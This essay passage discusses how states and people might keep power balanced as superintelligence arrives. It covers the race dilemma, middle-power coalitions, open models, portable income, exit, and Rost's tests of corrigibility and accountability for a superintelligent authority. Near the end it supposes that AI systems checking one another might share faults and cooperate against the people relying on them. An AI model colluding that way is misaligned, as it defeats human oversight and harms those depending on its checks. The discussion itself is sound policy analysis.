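Threats of sabotage would matter less if states chose not to race to build superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, as that case assumes, rivals would have good reason to attack before the project was finished, and losing control of the system would be catastrophic. Even if a state avoided both dangers, the few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else in their country. Residents could then lose their vote at a time when they had nowhere else to go.

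Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better when *q* is above one in nine, which doesn't require much trust. The requirement rises quickly if racing alone is worth more:

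| Value of racing alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| 12 | no chance is high enough |

In the last row, the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. RAND has reported on a study that finds the race between the United States and China could take this form. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. It considers a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but leaves the loser unharmed. A state that expected a safe loss would have less reason to race.

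Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary civilian AI. Their claim is harder to believe now that companies use the models they sell to the public to speed up their own research. There may still be time to negotiate, since Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is determined to race to superintelligence yet.

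### Pooling the strength of smaller states

Most countries cannot win such a race or threaten whoever might win it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers could preserve some technological independence by working together, although none of them alone can match the United States or China.

Many countries depend heavily on foreign suppliers for computing. In 2025, researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the AI data centres that other organisations used. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of Europe's cloud computing market and European firms had about 15%, according to Synergy Research Group. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after American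 sanctions. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court.

The extraction limit applies to these countries as customers. If imported AI is worth 100 a year to a country, and the best it could manage without imports is worth 20, the supplier, or the government behind it, can demand up to 80 in money or obedience. If a coalition built AI worth 70, that maximum would fall to 30. The coalition's AI could have this effect without being the best in the world or even being used much.

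Pooling computing power could make such a fallback realistic. Suppose the leader has 60 units, ten smaller states have 2 each, and the amount needed for a leading model quadruples every year. If only computing power mattered, each small state would be about two and a half years behind the leader on its own, but all ten together would be less than ten months behind.

Some small states also make things the leader needs. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines used to produce them. Such states could restrain a much richer country by jointly threatening to withhold supplies, until it learned to make them itself. But a strong country can use its allies' leverage for its own purposes. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019.

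Cooperation has so far been modest. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to take the lead. Teige's *Norway and Britain's AI Pact* (2026) reports that the two countries signed a statement of intent on 12 November to explore joint testing of AI and secure computing for public services. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden have joined France in setting up an AI defence centre, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026) suggests that Europe could diversify its supply of computing power through partnerships in the Gulf.

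Nine countries have signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) says it creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The declaration shows how a leading power can offer smaller states an alternative to relying on each other, though joining is not necessarily a mistake.

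Coalitions are weak mainly because the leader can win over their members one at a time, as Napoleon did with the German princes, and because members can let each other down without any encouragement, as the Hanseatic towns did. But a coalition can still be useful after some members leave. If three of the ten states in the example left, the other seven would still be only about a year behind the leader. That might be close enough to resist pressure at today's pace, but it would not be if the leader's progress became many times faster.

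### Spreading AI and the means of defence

Countries can also download a model instead of building one. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the leading ones, and once a country has a copy, no supplier can take it back. This could keep many jurisdictions independent and make it harder for one to dominate the rest. But countries would still need chips to run the models. Somebody would also have to keep publishing new models, and a developer with a decisive lead would have little reason to do so.

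Anyone can download a model whose weights are public. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for restricting the weights of models that could help terrorists carry out biological attacks or cyberattacks. Suppose a model makes a catastrophic attack possible, and each user has a one-in-ten-million chance of carrying one out in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 63% with ten million users, but one in ten thousand with a thousand users.

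Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a way to reduce this risk without putting a few organisations in charge of AI. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he called for faster work on technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He argued that freedom does better where defence is easy, such as in mountainous Switzerland and Zomia. Good defensive technology could give flat countries similar protection.

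Friedman's argument about protection agencies shows how this might work. With 100 in dispute, a power that wins nine fights in ten will accept even-handed arbitration only if fighting costs it at least 40. If better defences reduce its chance of winning to six in ten, a cost of 10 is enough.

Defence can also help an aggressor. Rendall and colleagues note a worry that AI could make a missile shield good enough to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, so that the country behind it could attack without fearing retaliation. Buterin's answer would be to choose defences that protect everyone and to share them, as with a vaccine, which gives nobody a military advantage if the whole world has it.

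A reasonable compromise would be to publish most models but hold back the most dangerous until defences catch up. Smaller states would still have AI for their schools, hospitals and factories. But the withheld models would likely include those that matter most in war, and smaller states would still depend on others for them.

### A guaranteed right to move, and an income that moves too

Even when there are many independent countries, people who want to leave their own need another to admit them. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone may leave any country, but does not oblige any other country to admit them. International bodies have sometimes helped. From 1922, the League of Nations sponsored identity papers for stateless refugees, called Nansen passports, which more than 50 governments eventually recognised. The League had no army, so the system depended on those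 governments' goodwill.

The European Union has gone much further. Its citizens can live and work in any member state, and its court can rule against governments that restrict this right. But the EU protects exit among states of fairly balanced strength, since its largest member, Germany, has less than a fifth of the population. A guarantor strong enough to restrain a dominant power could itself become a danger, like Scott Alexander's UniGov.

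In 2025, Buterin suggested a design that might ease this dilemma, though he meant it as a last resort against dangerous AI. Large AI chips would work only with weekly approval from several international bodies, and the approval would have to cover every chip or none. The bodies could therefore interrupt a bid for dominance but could not favor one country's chips over another's. The design uses much the same technology as Moldbug's locked weapons, but to limit power instead of securing it. However, the bodies might hesitate to stop every chip because that would also hurt hospitals and businesses, and a country that could make its own chips could leave out the lock.

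People would also find it easier to get into another country if they brought an income. Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving each citizen a key to a share of computing power, which they could use or lease out. If people could keep leasing out their share after moving abroad, it would provide an income like a portable pension.

In the earlier example, letting people keep their yearly payment of 50 after leaving cut the most their government could take from 72 to 22. Portable income would also give other governments a reason to want them, since someone who arrived with 50 a year could cover the 18 that their services cost.

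Existing payments vary in how portable they are. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but they lose the dividend if they move away for good. American retirees can draw Social Security in most countries. Britain also pays pensions abroad, but it does not raise them for nearly half a million people in countries such as Canada and Australia, so those pensions lose value to inflation.

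If *k* is the share of the payment that people can expect to keep after leaving, the extraction limit is 72 − 50*k*.

| Share of the payment people keep *k* | Most the government can take |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22 |
| 50% | 47 |
| 10% | 67 |
| 0% | 72 |

A fund that owned AI businesses in many countries would be hard for any one government to seize. But if 90% of the world's AI income came from one country, that country could cut off 90% of the payments, and *k* would be 10%. Even powerful states can lose access to wealth they hold abroad, as Russia did in 2022 when Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves.

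The best reply is that a government that cheats emigrants will frighten its other investors. Giving emigrants the same legal rights as ordinary shareholders would make them harder to single out. This could protect them from quite a powerful government as long as it still wanted investment, but it would do little to restrain one that no longer needed anybody's money.

### Limits inside the dominant power

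Republican thinkers such as Philip Pettit hold that people are unfree whenever someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Republicans have usually looked to voice for protection, but in *Exit Left* (2017) the political theorist Robert Taylor argues that they should make more use of exit. An employer cannot dominate workers who can easily take a similar job elsewhere, and Taylor applies the same reasoning to spouses and governments. He wants the state to give people enough resources to make leaving a real option.

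Taylor's argument depends on people having somewhere else to go. If only one government is left, its residents may still be able to choose between provinces, but they cannot escape the central government by moving. Exit cannot replace voice there, and if anything, people need voice to protect their choice of provinces.

Whether voice could restrain an authority far more capable than the people it governs is the subject of Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with a limited job, such as monitoring treaties. It tries to do that job, and human institutions can suspend it and must regularly renew its mandate. Rost then applies six tests:

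| Test | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | It has to explain itself and can face penalties | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails, and needs new theory |
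| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it breaks down | Fails, but better institutions might help |

Rost's most useful observation is that some of these safeguards would fail together. A parliament that can't follow a central bank's reasoning can still question its governor, check inflation and appoint someone else. But understanding a superintelligent authority's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions would all depend on the same ability to evaluate what it does. Suppose three checks each catch an abuse 80% of the time. All three would miss it less than 1% of the time if they failed independently, but 20% of the time if they always failed together.

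One could object that Rost's choice of tests determined the conclusion. The tests come from democratic theory, which assumes that people can understand those who govern them, so an authority beyond their understanding was bound to fail. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. For example, central banks largely pass on accountability, while software that helps judges decide sentences partly fails on legitimacy. These results show that the tests can tell institutions apart, but not that anything much more capable than people could ever pass them. Rost accepts that a framework with other commitments might be more permissive.

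Exit is less vulnerable to this problem than the other safeguards. People don't have to understand a government's reasoning to notice that their cousins across the border live better. Rost says that judging an authority by its results requires a credible idea of what would have happened without it, and an independent country next door offers a rough one. This strengthens Taylor's case for keeping several governments, and it means that people would lose a way of judging the last government as well as a way of escaping it. (An AI that controlled the news could still mislead them about life across the border.)

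Within a single dominant power, dividing control of AI could keep the checks on its government partly independent of one another. Courts, the legislature and opposition parties could each have AI systems from different developers to help them examine what the government's systems were doing. Rost thinks having several AI systems check each other might reduce the danger of both domination and total breakdown. Katzke and Futerman want any superintelligence to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' orders. Both ideas assume that the systems are independent and work as their designers intended. Systems that had learned the same faults in training might fail together, or might cooperate against the people relying on them.

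Limits of this kind do not depend on other countries being strong, so in principle they could withstand any advantage over the outside world. But whoever controls the most powerful AI might be able to abolish them. As long as governments need human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, those people can refuse to help abolish the limits. Limits that are well established by the time AI can replace those people have a better chance of lasting, though their survival might then depend largely on how the AI systems were built. The limits would protect foreigners only if the country's citizens or constitution gave foreigners some rights.

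### What has to come first

The proposals differ most in how much they could still do after one power had a decisive lead.

| Proposal | Condition it mainly repairs | Before a decisive lead | After one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | No jurisdiction can take over the others | Could prevent the lead, at some risk of war | Almost useless |
| Coalitions of smaller states | Many independent jurisdictions | Most useful while the leader needs their supplies | Weak, unless the leader still needs something |
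| Open models and shared defences | No jurisdiction can take over the others | Narrow the gap and raise the cost of attack | Still usable, but increasingly outdated |
| Guarantor of movement | People can move and be admitted | Possible while strength is widely spread | Only with the leader's consent |
| Portable income | Governments lose something when residents leave | Easier to agree before anyone knows who will win | Only if the leader keeps paying |
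| Voice and divided control | None directly, but they limit a power people cannot leave | Has to be built while people's cooperation still matters | The main protection left |

Nearly all of these proposals have to start early. In RAND's simulations, even strong efforts to hold back a leader with self-improving AI usually failed if they began only once the leader was five times as rich as its rival. Voice and divided control could help the most after one power has pulled ahead, but a government that already had obedient AI would have little reason to introduce them.

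Governments have to decide without knowing whether anyone will gain a decisive lead, so it matters whether each proposal would help or harm if no one does. A coalition that shared computing power would still have cheaper and more reliable AI. People would also benefit from vaccines, secure software, pensions they could take abroad, and courts able to check what the government's AI was doing. Sabotage is much harder to justify by this standard, because a state that misread its rival's progress could start a war over a lead that would have faded by itself.
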